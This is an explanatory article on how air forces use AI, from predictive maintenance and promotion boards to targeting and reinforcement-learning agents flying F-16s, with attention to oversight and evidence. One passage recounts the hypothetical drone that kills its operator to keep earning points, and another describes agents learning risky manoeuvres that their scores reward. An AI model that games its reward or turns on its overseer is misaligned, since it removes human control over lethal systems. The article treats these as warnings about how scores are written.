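# Artificial intelligence in national air forces: what early deployments show about oversight and reliability

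## What air forces use AI for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a person's judgement. In an air force, that work ranges from predicting which fuel pump will fail next to choosing targets and flying a fighter. Computers have helped with such tasks for decades, and most of the older software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as lighting a warning lamp when oil pressure falls below a set figure. Most newer systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, such as sensor readings from pumps that failed and pumps that didn't. Engineers don't write the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it.

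Learned models are harder to oversee than hand-written rules. An inspector can read a rule and dispute it, but mostly has to test a learned model by feeding it cases and counting its mistakes. The results only apply to cases like the ones tested. Many products use both, so a buyer can't tell from the word "AI" on a contract which kind of checking the software needs.

### Support, recommendation and control

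How much harm an AI system can do depends largely on where its output goes. The output may go to a mechanic or clerk (support), to a commander choosing among plans and targets (recommendation), or directly to an aircraft's controls (control).

Air forces use AI for support work, which covers maintenance, storage, paperwork and personnel. These systems take in sensor readings, repair records and forms, and produce forecasts, schedules or drafts. The US Air Force's PANDA platform, made by C3 AI, monitors aircraft components so that mechanics can replace a part before it breaks. A false alarm wastes a good part and some hours of labour. If PANDA misses a failure, the aircraft is no worse off than it would have been without the software, provided the mechanics have kept up their ordinary inspections.

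Mistakes in some support work can have more serious consequences. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet on government contracting, describes an app called A-MSP that munitions teams use to plan storage. Safety rules require crews to keep certain munitions a set distance apart, and a bad plan could let an explosion in one store set off another. The same article covers a proposal to use AI in promotion boards, where an error could end someone's career. David Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted member, says the Air Force is automating only parts of the process and that people, not AI, still pick the officers.

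Recommendation systems use intelligence reports, imagery, and the positions of friendly and enemy forces to produce a list of suggested targets or a course of action, meaning a plan that matches aircraft, weapons and timing to a military problem. A wrong suggestion does harm only if a commander accepts it. It may then lead to a wasted sortie, a crew sent into air defences missing from the plan, or civilian deaths. The harm from an error therefore depends heavily on how well suggestions are checked before a commander accepts them.

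Control means that software flies the aircraft, using sensor data and a human's order to decide how it moves. Flight control software, the autopilot, keeps the aircraft stable and does not necessarily use machine learning. Mission autonomy software sits above it and turns an order such as "patrol here" into tactical behaviour. An error can destroy the aircraft or kill people nearby within seconds, and no one checks the output first. The US Air Force's main programme of this kind is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a semi-autonomous jet that flies with crewed fighters. Drones that a pilot steers from the ground are not included, since a person still does the flying. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* opens with the service's nearly two decades of remotely piloted operations, then discusses the more autonomous aircraft that its leaders expect to follow.

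### From finding a target to assessing a strike

American officers divide an attack into six steps and call the sequence the kill chain. They find something that might be a target, fix its identity and location, and track it if it moves. They then choose a weapon and obtain permission to use it (a step called "target"), engage, and assess the damage, after which they may repeat the sequence. Software can help with any step. An image-recognition model may search satellite pictures for launchers, a planning tool may match aircraft to those launchers, and another model may compare pictures from before and after the strike.

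A person can also make decisions at any step, in one of two positions. A person is *in the loop* when the system waits for approval before it acts. For example, a fighter pilot is in the loop if a drone wingman (an uncrewed combat aircraft that takes orders from a crewed one) needs the pilot's consent before it fires a missile. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts unless someone stops it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in everyday use on US Air Force F-16s, works this way. When a crash looks imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls it up without waiting for the pilot's consent, though the pilot can override it. This system runs on hand-written rules, so the distinction applies whether or not a system uses machine learning.

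Either phrase describes a single step, but people often use it as though it described the whole chain. An officer may approve every strike and still rely entirely on software that picked the building out of old imagery. Whether he catches a mistake then depends on how many minutes he has and on target vetting, the check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current.

Air forces want AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The Department of the Air Force (2026), the civilian-led body that oversees the US Air Force and Space Force, lists "Accelerate the Kill Chain" first among its goals for AI. The military case is serious, because a mobile missile launcher can drive away while staff deliberate. But if air forces save time by cutting back on checks, the human will still be in the loop but will do less checking.

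### Automation bias, distribution shift and testing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a colleague's. A large volume of output makes it worse. ExecutiveGov reports that, by the US Air Force's own count, two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour during the service's 2025 DASH experiments, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need nearly seventeen hours, so in practice an officer reads a handful and trusts the rest, along with whatever sorting put that handful on top. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the solutions.

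*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a maintenance model was trained on years of peacetime flying at home bases, and the air force then sends the same jets to a desert war at three times the sortie rate. The software still runs and its forecasts look as firm as before, but they may be wrong. Distribution shift is hard to handle in war because the enemy changes conditions on purpose, through jamming, camouflage and decoys. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, an Air Force spokesperson claims that the service's virtual test environments "accurately mirror" the conditions of front-line units with poor or no connections. Testing in these environments is the right remedy if they match those conditions, but the spokesperson gives no measurement of how closely they do.

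*Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *operational testing* checks whether ordinary users can do the mission with it in realistic conditions. For a munitions-storage app, developmental testers would generate many plans and confirm that each one keeps every pair of munitions the required distance apart. Operational testers would give the app to a regular munitions crew, along with the base's real, incomplete records and a delivery that arrives early, and check whether the crew stores the munitions safely. A system can pass developmental tests and fail operational ones, because automation bias rarely shows up until ordinary users work with the system, and distribution shift shows up only if the test conditions are realistic enough.

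### Announcement, contract, demonstration, fielding, combat

A claim that an air force has an AI system may refer to anything from a stated plan to use in combat. An *announcement* is a statement of intent. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* reports one example, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's target of 500 Mass Modular Aircraft, a cheap uncrewed type, by 2032. A *contract* commits money, though the product may not exist yet. The Air Force has hired World Wide Technology for $40 million to build a centre that uses AI to watch its networks for intruders. In a *demonstration*, such as DASH, the system works under conditions that the organisers chose. Ordinary units use a *fielded* system in their daily work, as munitions teams in Air Force Global Strike Command use A-MSP. In *combat use*, people rely on the system against an enemy, as US forces relied on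 the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, in the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

A system can be far along this scale while claims about its performance remain poorly supported. PANDA is in service, but the best-known figure for it is a forecast by its seller, C3 AI, whose chief technology officer, Ed Abbo, said it "has the potential" to raise aircraft availability by up to 25 percent. The claim that the A-MSP app cuts storage planning from weeks to minutes also comes from its maker, Virtualitics. ExecutiveGov, whose article also sells tickets to a defence-industry conference, cites no independent check of either figure.

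Outsiders sometimes can't place a system on the scale. The Air Force's latest modernisation plan, Force Design 2026, centres on sensors, AI and autonomous aircraft, but much of it remains classified, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force announces new focus on sensors and autonomous warfare*.

### Who equips and who fights

The US Air Force recruits, trains and equips forces, while a joint command drawn from all the services plans the campaign and gives the orders. That command answers to the president through the defence secretary. France has a similar split. In the Armée de l'Air et de l'Espace's *Le ciel pour champ de bataille* (2025) ("The sky as battlefield"), the service's chief, General Jérôme Bellanger, writes that he is responsible for preparing his aviators for combat, while operations come under the chief of the defence staff.

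The targeting system used in an air campaign often does not belong to the air force. Joint commands, for example, use Maven to nominate targets that Air Force crews and others may then strike. The Air Force may have tested its jets and bombs for years but had little say over the software that produced the target list. If a strike goes wrong, the people who bought the software, those who approved the target and those who flew the mission may belong to three organisations, each with its own inquiry and its own view of where the fault lay.

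### The "AI-first force"

The US Air Force's promises about AI are mainly in the strategy that the department released in April 2026. The stated vision is an "AI-first force", and in his foreword Meink calls for moving from deliberate experimentation to use across the whole organisation. The strategy's five mission areas are combat decisions, readiness and supply, office work and personnel, training and simulation, and research and development. Most of these are support functions, but the combat decisions area includes both recommendation and control, since it covers better-informed commanders and autonomous capabilities.

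Three of the department's commitments concern oversight. It will give priority to vendors whose models it can use for "any lawful purpose", so that US law rather than company policy sets the limits. A supplier that forbids certain military uses of its model would presumably get lower priority. The department will also shift its Data and AI Board from managing risk to what it calls "aggressive barrier removal". Problems that the board can't solve may go to a Barrier Removal Board in the Pentagon, which can waive any requirement not based on statute.

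The remaining commitment is that testers will gather "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". This is reasonable in one respect, because software changes every few weeks and a two-year test certifies a version nobody runs any more. The Department of the Air Force therefore wants continuous assessment, with rigour in proportion to the mission's risk and fallbacks for when systems fail. But the word "sufficient" is a problem, because the strategy sets no error rate and no procedure for settling a dispute between a tester and the official who wants the system. The department says that official's "primary responsibility" is to deliver capability at speed. The laws the strategy names as binding concern information technology, privacy, accessibility and records. The list is open-ended, but it includes no law on weapons. The strategy mentions humans in the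 loop in a passage about redesigning work processes, which refers to the skills these people must acquire but not to who approves a strike.

Bellanger's French document sets out a vision for a whole air force and gives AI only a little space. He writes that combat AI changes targeting, planning and command. He warns that other powers may choose to remove the restraints on these tools and radically speed up their decisions, which the Americans treat as a goal. He says France must prepare for that by weighing the ethical, political, technological and military questions it raises, but he does not answer the ethical ones. The American strategy has no comparable passage, though in practice the two services may be closer than this suggests. Bellanger also wants mass digitisation to speed up French decisions, accepts occasional setbacks in order to buy equipment faster, and promises to re-examine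 the service's regulatory requirements.

Oversight also needs people who understand the software. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* summarises a separate hiring and training plan that the department approved in the same month. The department wants faster hiring, competitive pay incentives and a "dual-track" career that lets AI specialists rise without becoming managers. All personnel are to reach a baseline of AI literacy. People in AI jobs, or applying for them, will have to prove their skill, whereas completing a course used to be enough. That last change is the most useful for safety, since someone who has only completed a course is poorly prepared to challenge a model's output. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* that researchers at RAND, a research institute that does much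 of its work for the Pentagon, have since urged the service to treat AI skills as a matter of readiness for war and to build them through short certificates that add up over a career.

The strategy sets out what the department wants and why, but leaves how to achieve it to an implementation plan, which Military Times noted in April had no release date. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops, buys and maintains the service's equipment, has since produced its own plan, dated 1 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes four phases, and the command must meet the criteria of each before it starts the next. (The command now writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI" for the same software, because a presidential order of that month requires the term in official documents.) The command is more cautious than the department. In its own AI strategy,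 published with the plan, it tells staff to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, and the plan ties each phase to a civilian standard for managing AI risk. In the first phase, which lasts roughly six months, the command takes stock of what it already has and enters every AI use in a department-wide registry called CLARA.

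## Maintenance, mission support and office tools

The Pentagon first told its services in 2002 to try predictive maintenance, which aims to replace a part shortly before it breaks. Otherwise, mechanics can wait for the part to fail (reactive maintenance), which may strand an aircraft at a remote airfield, or replace it on a fixed schedule (preventive maintenance), which throws away parts that are still usable. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of a tyre. A schedule might require a new tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. With a good forecast, mechanics would change it when it had worn down.

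### From sensor to mechanic

Predictive maintenance starts with sensor readings from the aircraft, such as temperature and vibration, and mechanics' records of when each part failed and what they did about it. Engineers use both to build a failure model, which links patterns in the readings to the failures that followed. For example, a bearing that vibrates more each week may be close to cracking. The model may use machine learning, though GAO notes that it doesn't have to.

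When a part's estimated risk of failure passes a threshold, the software sends an alert. A mechanic then decides whether to inspect the part, replace it or leave it until the next scheduled check. The mechanic's findings should go back into the records so that engineers can correct the model.

To see how much a mechanic should trust an alert, suppose an air force monitors 1,000 parts, of which 20 are about to fail. Its model catches 80 percent of the failing parts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

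| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Healthy | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts, or about one in four, flag parts that are actually failing. The model catches most failures and clears 95 percent of healthy parts, but healthy parts outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so the 5 percent it wrongly flags account for most of the alerts.

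The alerts are still useful because a part picked at random has a 2 percent chance of being about to fail, and an alert raises that to about 25 percent. That is a good reason to inspect the part, but a weaker reason to replace it. Replacing all 65 flagged parts without inspecting them would be worthwhile only if an unplanned failure cost more than about four planned replacements (65 divided by 16). A part whose failure could bring down the aircraft easily meets that threshold, but a reading lamp probably doesn't.

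Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the model, which already misses four failures, will then miss more. Those four matter little while scheduled inspections continue, but part of the promised saving comes from doing fewer inspections. Officials told GAO that mechanics must not set aside safety-critical preventive work, and that anyone who decides to inspect less often must be sure of the analysis.

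GAO also reports one airline's claim that its alerts are valid more than 95 percent of the time. In the example above, a single false alarm among the 980 healthy parts would lower the share of valid alerts to 94 percent (16 of 17). Either the airline's model is remarkably good or the airline counts an alert as valid whenever it leads a mechanic to some sign of wear. An air force that quotes a figure like this needs to define "valid."

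### What the auditors found

As of June 2022, twenty years after the first policy on predictive maintenance, none of the American services still regularly replaced parts based on forecasts of failure. The US Air Force had begun work on the method in 2016, tried it on a few components of its KC-135 tankers in 2019 and expanded that effort in 2021.

Air Force officials told GAO that predictive maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled work and avoided $1.2 million in costs in less than two years. They estimated savings of $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers. They also said a contractor had used the data to find a shorted wire in a B-1 that mechanics had been unable to locate.

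The C-5 figures are less impressive when broken down. The 84 hours of work avoided across eight aircraft come to about ten hours each over nearly two years. The saving is over $14,000 per hour avoided, so it presumably includes much more than labour, such as parts or delays. The figure may be fair, but officials had to estimate what would have happened without the forecasts, and the Air Force had no specific measure of predictive maintenance to check their estimate against.

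Such a measure is hard to build because once a mechanic removes a part, nobody sees whether it would have failed. Someone has to take the part apart and look for damage, and the records have to show that a forecast prompted the removal. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) recommended a standard way to identify parts removed because of a forecast. According to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance*, the Air Force had two dashboards tracking maintenance data for 16 weapon systems, but nobody can count the false alarms without knowing which removals came from forecasts.

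The US Navy got further by dividing maintenance on its F/A-18 fighters into reactive, preventive and predictive work and setting a goal of halving the reactive share, from 40 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. This measure is useful but incomplete, because mechanics who replaced many healthy parts after false alarms would also raise the predictive share.

GAO made four recommendations to the Air Force, and the service has carried out two. It put its Rapid Sustainment Office in charge in April 2023 and updated its plan the following month. The other two are to make a plan with measurable goals and to monitor results regularly. The Air Force agreed with both and promised the first by December 2025 and the second by June 2026. In January 2026 GAO still listed both as open and had received no update. The Navy showed that the task is possible by completing its versions of both by April 2025,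 with measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour.

The lack of an agreed measure matters more now that the department's April 2026 strategy calls for more AI in maintenance, as Military Times reported. Without one, for example, C3 AI's forecast that PANDA will raise aircraft availability is hard to test. Availability also depends on budgets, spare parts and how hard the Air Force flies its jets, any of which could hide the software's effect or be mistaken for it.

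An accurate alert doesn't help if the mechanic ignores it or has no spare part. Officials from all four services told GAO that mechanics sometimes doubted the predictions, and that overworked crews hesitated to fix something that wasn't broken yet. Some of the doubt was justified. In the Navy's first shipboard demonstration, sailors failed to act on alerts partly because the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, and in a second demonstration on the same ship the sailors acted on more alerts. The problem in these cases was too little trust in the software, whereas the better-known danger, automation bias, is too much.

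The shortage of spares was harder to fix. When GAO's auditors visited, the Air Force had no extra parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135, and shortages also limited the work on the B-1. Planners set stock levels partly from past replacement rates, but predictive maintenance initially raises demand because it requires a new part before the old one has failed and gone back for overhaul. The Rapid Sustainment Office had no authority to increase the supply. A false alarm can therefore waste a few hours of labour and use up a spare that another aircraft needs to fly.

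GAO audited only American services and left out the F-35 and uncrewed aircraft. Its results may not apply to other air forces. A country with thirty jets of one type has far fewer past failures to build a model from, and a model built on American flying may fit that country's operations badly.

### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

Mission support tools help crews and their controllers during a flight. Air Mobility Command, which runs the US Air Force's transport aircraft, has spent years developing one called NITMRE with partners such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In an example from Air & Space Forces Magazine, if bad weather closes Wake Island in the Pacific, controllers could use NITMRE to find every flight heading there, then tell the crews over secure chat to turn around.

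On 12 May 2026, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate subcommittee that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The tool passes intelligence to crews and is not a maintenance system.

Conley described it when a senator asked for examples of AI already in use. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026), a small team in his command had formed for a different job. On the first day of the war, its members realised that MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones flown from the ground, and other aircraft were at risk. Staff needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about threats to a crew. The team used what Conley called "AI bots" to downgrade the information to secret and deliver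 it to the cockpit two to three seconds after detection.

A top-secret report may reveal how an agency obtained it, so someone normally has to remove those details before the report can be shared at a lower classification. The software exposes a source if it removes too little, and if it removes too much or garbles a position, a crew may fly into the missile's range or abandon a mission needlessly. Conley said that humans were now "on the loop" instead of in the process throughout. At two to three seconds per message, they can hardly read each one before it goes out.

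It is unclear how many people used the tool. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) says "nine crew members" used the bots, but in the transcript Conley refers to "an MQ-9 crew", so "nine" looks like a mishearing of "MQ-9". Conley did not name the software or say what kind of AI it contained.

Conley said that "we have data" showing the aircraft saved, but he gave no number or aircraft types and did not explain how his command decided that an aircraft would otherwise have been lost. The senator answered "Great" and moved on to the next general. The claim doesn't appear in Conley's written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement for the Record* (Conley, 2026). In it, he acknowledges combat losses and praises a different system, which helps analysts process video from aircraft.

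Air Force Times put those losses at a reported 24 Reapers, along with an F-15E and an A-10 that hostile fire brought down over Iran. A week later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* raised the Reaper figure to nearly 30, citing people familiar with the matter. The losses don't refute Conley's claim, since the Air Force might have lost many more aircraft without the tool. Iran also hit some of the drones on the ground, where a warning to the crew would have been little help.

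To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how many warnings the tool sent, how many were correct and how often crews changed course because of them. It would also help to compare losses per hour flown within range of Iranian missiles, with and without the tool. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general who flew MQ-9s, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an "important unknown" was how often Reapers orbited within range of those missiles compared with crewed aircraft. If the team had the tool working from the first day, as Air Force Times reported, there is no earlier period in this war to use for comparison.

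I would expect a warning that arrives in three seconds to save some aircraft that a warning after twenty minutes would not.

 Conley's claim is therefore plausible, but the public evidence for it is his word.

### Language models for staff work

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can draft letters, summarise files and answer questions, but its fluent writing can contain false statements. Perez, a technology reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, reports that the US Air Force has adopted GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, as its single platform for such tools. The Marine Corps had recently made the same choice. A single platform is easier to secure than dozens of separate ones, but a fault in it would affect every office at once.

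The Pentagon's leaders want to move quickly. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI in war, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to over three million users. This is a weak argument for office tools, because a successful air campaign is very little evidence that a language model can summarise a personnel file correctly, and most of those users will never plan a strike.

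*US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (Aviation A2Z, 2026) reports that the service is testing whether AI can prepare the packages that boards read when deciding on promotions and awards. David Wolfe insists that people will still make the selections. He complains that the current system fills vacancies without finding the right person for each job, and he hopes that clearer packages will help board members choose well.

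Preparing files for a promotion board is harder to separate from selecting candidates than Wolfe suggests. A board member with hundreds of files relies on whatever the summary puts first, and an officer whose summary leaves out a difficult deployment may lose a promotion without learning why. Air Force Times describes the planned use as "screening and ranking", which goes well beyond organizing paperwork. Software that ranks candidates is making a recommendation, even if people take the final vote.

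The US Army has gone further, announcing in autumn 2025 that it was using AI to screen out uncompetitive candidates so that its boards would have fewer decisions to make. The Navy is expanding a pilot program that suggests a sailor's next job based on skills and experience. Sailors can see a bad suggestion and object to it, but a human may never read the file of a soldier whom the software wrongly screens out unless the Army checks a sample of the rejected files.

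Training is one safeguard. Wolfe's AI Action Team, which he began assembling in December 2025, has grown from about 30 people to about 100 and is preparing a basic course for the whole force. Its members also advise leaders on ethical problems. But board members can't learn from a course what a particular summary has left out. The Air Force could test whether such omissions affect selections by having one board review the original records and another review AI-prepared packages for the same candidates, then comparing their choices. Since two human boards would disagree on some candidates anyway, it would need a third board, also using the original records, to work out how much of the difference came from the software.

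## AI agents flying F-16s

When software flies a fighter, the jet responds to each command before anyone has reviewed it. The US military has tested such software since 2020, at first only in simulators and since December 2022 in real F-16s with a pilot on board. Most of the work belongs to two programmes of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Air Combat Evolution (ACE) dealt mainly with dogfights, in which the pilots are close enough to see each other. Its successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on combat beyond visual range, in which crews find each other with sensors and fire missiles from many miles away.

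Engineers call the software an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions that serve a goal. This type of mission autonomy software works at a higher level of control than the F-16's own flight control computer.

### Training by trial and error

Engineers train these agents by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. In a simulator, the agent receives the state of the fight, such as its own speed and altitude and the opponent's position. It then issues a command and gains or loses points depending on what happens next. The training program adjusts the agent's internal numbers to make commands that led to high scores more likely. Over a very large number of simulated fights, this produces a *policy*, a rule that turns any state into a command.

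Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the points earned at one step. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier points count more than later ones.

The points that engineers assign to wins and crashes determine how much risk the agent takes. Suppose a win earns 10 points. A cautious attack that wins 40 percent of the time and never ends in a crash is worth 4 points on average. A steep diving attack that wins 70 percent of the time but hits the ground in 20 percent of attempts is worth 7 points minus a fifth of the crash penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, the dive is worth 5 and the agent learns to dive. The cautious attack becomes the better choice only when the penalty is more than 15 points.

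In 2023 Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton described an extreme version of this problem at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In his account, a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites killed its operator, who kept forbidding strikes. The story went viral as an account of a real simulation, but *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that a service spokesperson said no such simulation had taken place and called it a "hypothetical thought experiment". The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. It is still a fair warning about how to write a score, because a drone scored only on destroyed sites misses points whenever its operator forbids a strike. But an agent could learn to attack its operator only if engineers had put an operator it could attack into the simulator and left that attack unpunished.

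DARPA's first public test of air combat agents was the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. The trials ended with an agent beating a human who flew a digital F-16, according to Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*. DARPA started with dogfights because human pilots also have to master basic manoeuvres before they attempt harder missions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second. Its designers trained several policies for different parts of a fight and another that chose among them from moment to moment. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. That was impressive in 2020, but a person in a simulator feels no g-forces and risks nothing, and the agents had flown only the simulated jet.

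### From the simulator to the X-62A

The first real aircraft the agents flew was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to early December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI test flights that month. AFRL's agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while DARPA's dogfought simulated opponents. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies supplied agents for DARPA's share of the tests, which took 17 hours. DARPA's programme manager told the press that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

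Such differences are normal because a simulator only approximates the aircraft. If a jet rolls at 200 degrees a second and responds a tenth of a second later than the simulator predicted, it ends up 20 degrees from the predicted roll angle. The agent then has to correct an error that never occurred in training, and its correction also takes effect late. This problem is called distribution shift, and an agent may be especially prone to it because training rewards any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that works only in the simulator.

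The ACE team spent much of the following year making corrections. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the X-62A made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the agents and supporting software differed considerably from the original versions by the end of the programme.

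In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first test of its kind. An officer at the Test Pilot School told The Debrief that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones before flying the two jets nose to nose. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agent stayed within the safety rules of those fights, but it doesn't show how well the agent fought, and DARPA and the Air Force never published who won.

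In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while an AI agent flew it at more than 550 miles an hour and up to five times the force of gravity. Reporters from two news organisations watched after agreeing to publish nothing until the flight was over (Fortune, 2024). Kendall said afterwards that it was "a security risk not to have" the technology. The flight showed his confidence in the safety arrangements, but one demonstration adds little to the test record.

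### Correcting the agent and the simulator

A later project at Edwards, Have Remy, shows more clearly how engineers prepare an agent for a real aircraft. In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, on agents that dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulations whose conditions changed at random. An agent that has learned to handle many slightly different simulated aircraft should also handle a real one, if the real one falls within the range simulated. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about half a dozen live flights.

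The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet and tried to dodge a simulated missile. The crew took back the controls when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

Fighter pilots would recognise most of the manoeuvres. In one case, though, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, instead of banking left and pulling back. The crew floated out of their seats in a long outside turn. Pilots avoid this because the human body tolerates far less force in that direction, but presumably the agent's score did not penalise it. The manoeuvre may be a good way to dodge a missile, but a crewed wingman nearby would not expect it.

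Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says the flights covered over 100 test points and showed "robust" transfer from simulation to the real aircraft. The company gives no figure for how closely the two matched. Participants told Aerospace America that they were judging the training method, not whether the agents escaped, because some missiles were impossible to avoid. That is a sensible aim for a school project, but it leaves unclear how well the agents could evade missiles.

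Lockheed also says its engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in flight. To improve the simulator, engineers replay the recorded commands, compare the simulated path with the flown one and look for where they diverge. If the real jet responded more slowly, they lengthen the delay in the simulator, then retrain the agent and rerun the earlier tests. Lockheed claims to have developed, debugged and tested such updates within hours. That speed helps when a test aircraft is waiting on the runway, but it also means that the agent on a given flight may differ from the version that passed tests a week earlier.

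### Real sensors

Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who ran AIR until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the ACE agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. No pilot has perfect information in combat. Having it removes much of the difficulty of fighting beyond visual range, where a sensor may lose the target, report a decoy or show one aircraft where there are two.

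In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School fitted the X-62A with a Lockheed infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft by its heat, and had an agent use the readings to intercept a real T-38 training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes that count to Lockheed, which supplied the sensor. Neither article says how many attempts failed, what counted as an intercept or whether the T-38 tried to get away. The result does show that an agent can steer by a live sensor, whereas earlier tests had mostly relied on perfect information.

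DARPA's main effort has moved to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force has modified six ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The modification kit lets an agent fly the jet without changes to the aircraft's core software, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) also reports that an automatic throttle lets the agent control thrust, and that engineers designed the hardware to keep the agent within set flight limits.

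AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes check flights in June 2026, which followed ground tests and simulation going back to 2024. In July, an agent flew one of the jets for the first time. The pilot handled take-off and landing and, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reports, stood ready to take over at any moment. Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the test squadrons when the first jets arrived, has promised that a VENOM aircraft will never fly without a human on board.

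Valpiani told Aerospace America that all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. HAVE HEAT is at least a partial exception, but VENOM goes further. Its agents must use the same sensors and radios as the rest of the F-16 fleet, so testers can compare them with human crews on fairly equal terms. DARPA has spent over $132 million on AIR. It declined to say which contractors built the agents, so outsiders can't check whether a company's agent has a record elsewhere.

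### A syllabus written for people

The agents at Eglin follow a course much like a human pilot's. Valpiani's plan starts with dogfights and moves on to one-against-one fights at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Two-against-two fights follow, in which an agent must also communicate, stay clear of its partner and divide up targets. The last stage is four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to learn. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare, such as jamming, and simulated missiles.

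In *Debrief*, Trimble reports for Aviation Week that new problems have arisen during the agents' training. He says the first sorties introduced them to tactical intercepts, whereas Valpiani had planned to begin with dogfights. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, which may explain the change. DARPA's own announcement of the first flight lists no failures, but it quotes Valpiani conceding that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it (DARPA, 2026).

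Passing a syllabus designed for human pilots is weaker evidence of ability for an AI agent than for a student. An instructor who passes a student on dogfighting can assume things the test never covered, such as that the student would break off if an airliner entered the area. An agent has learned only what its training rewarded, so examiners have to test behavior that instructors normally take for granted. The syllabus is still useful because it raises the difficulty in steps and gives testers human results to compare with.

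VENOM also runs developmental and operational testing at the same time to save months. Operational testers then see problems while engineers can still fix them cheaply, but their results go out of date as engineers change the agent. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, AIR's new manager, told Shephard in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that he plans to move from single aircraft to several flying together, which will make each change harder to retest.

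### Runtime assurance

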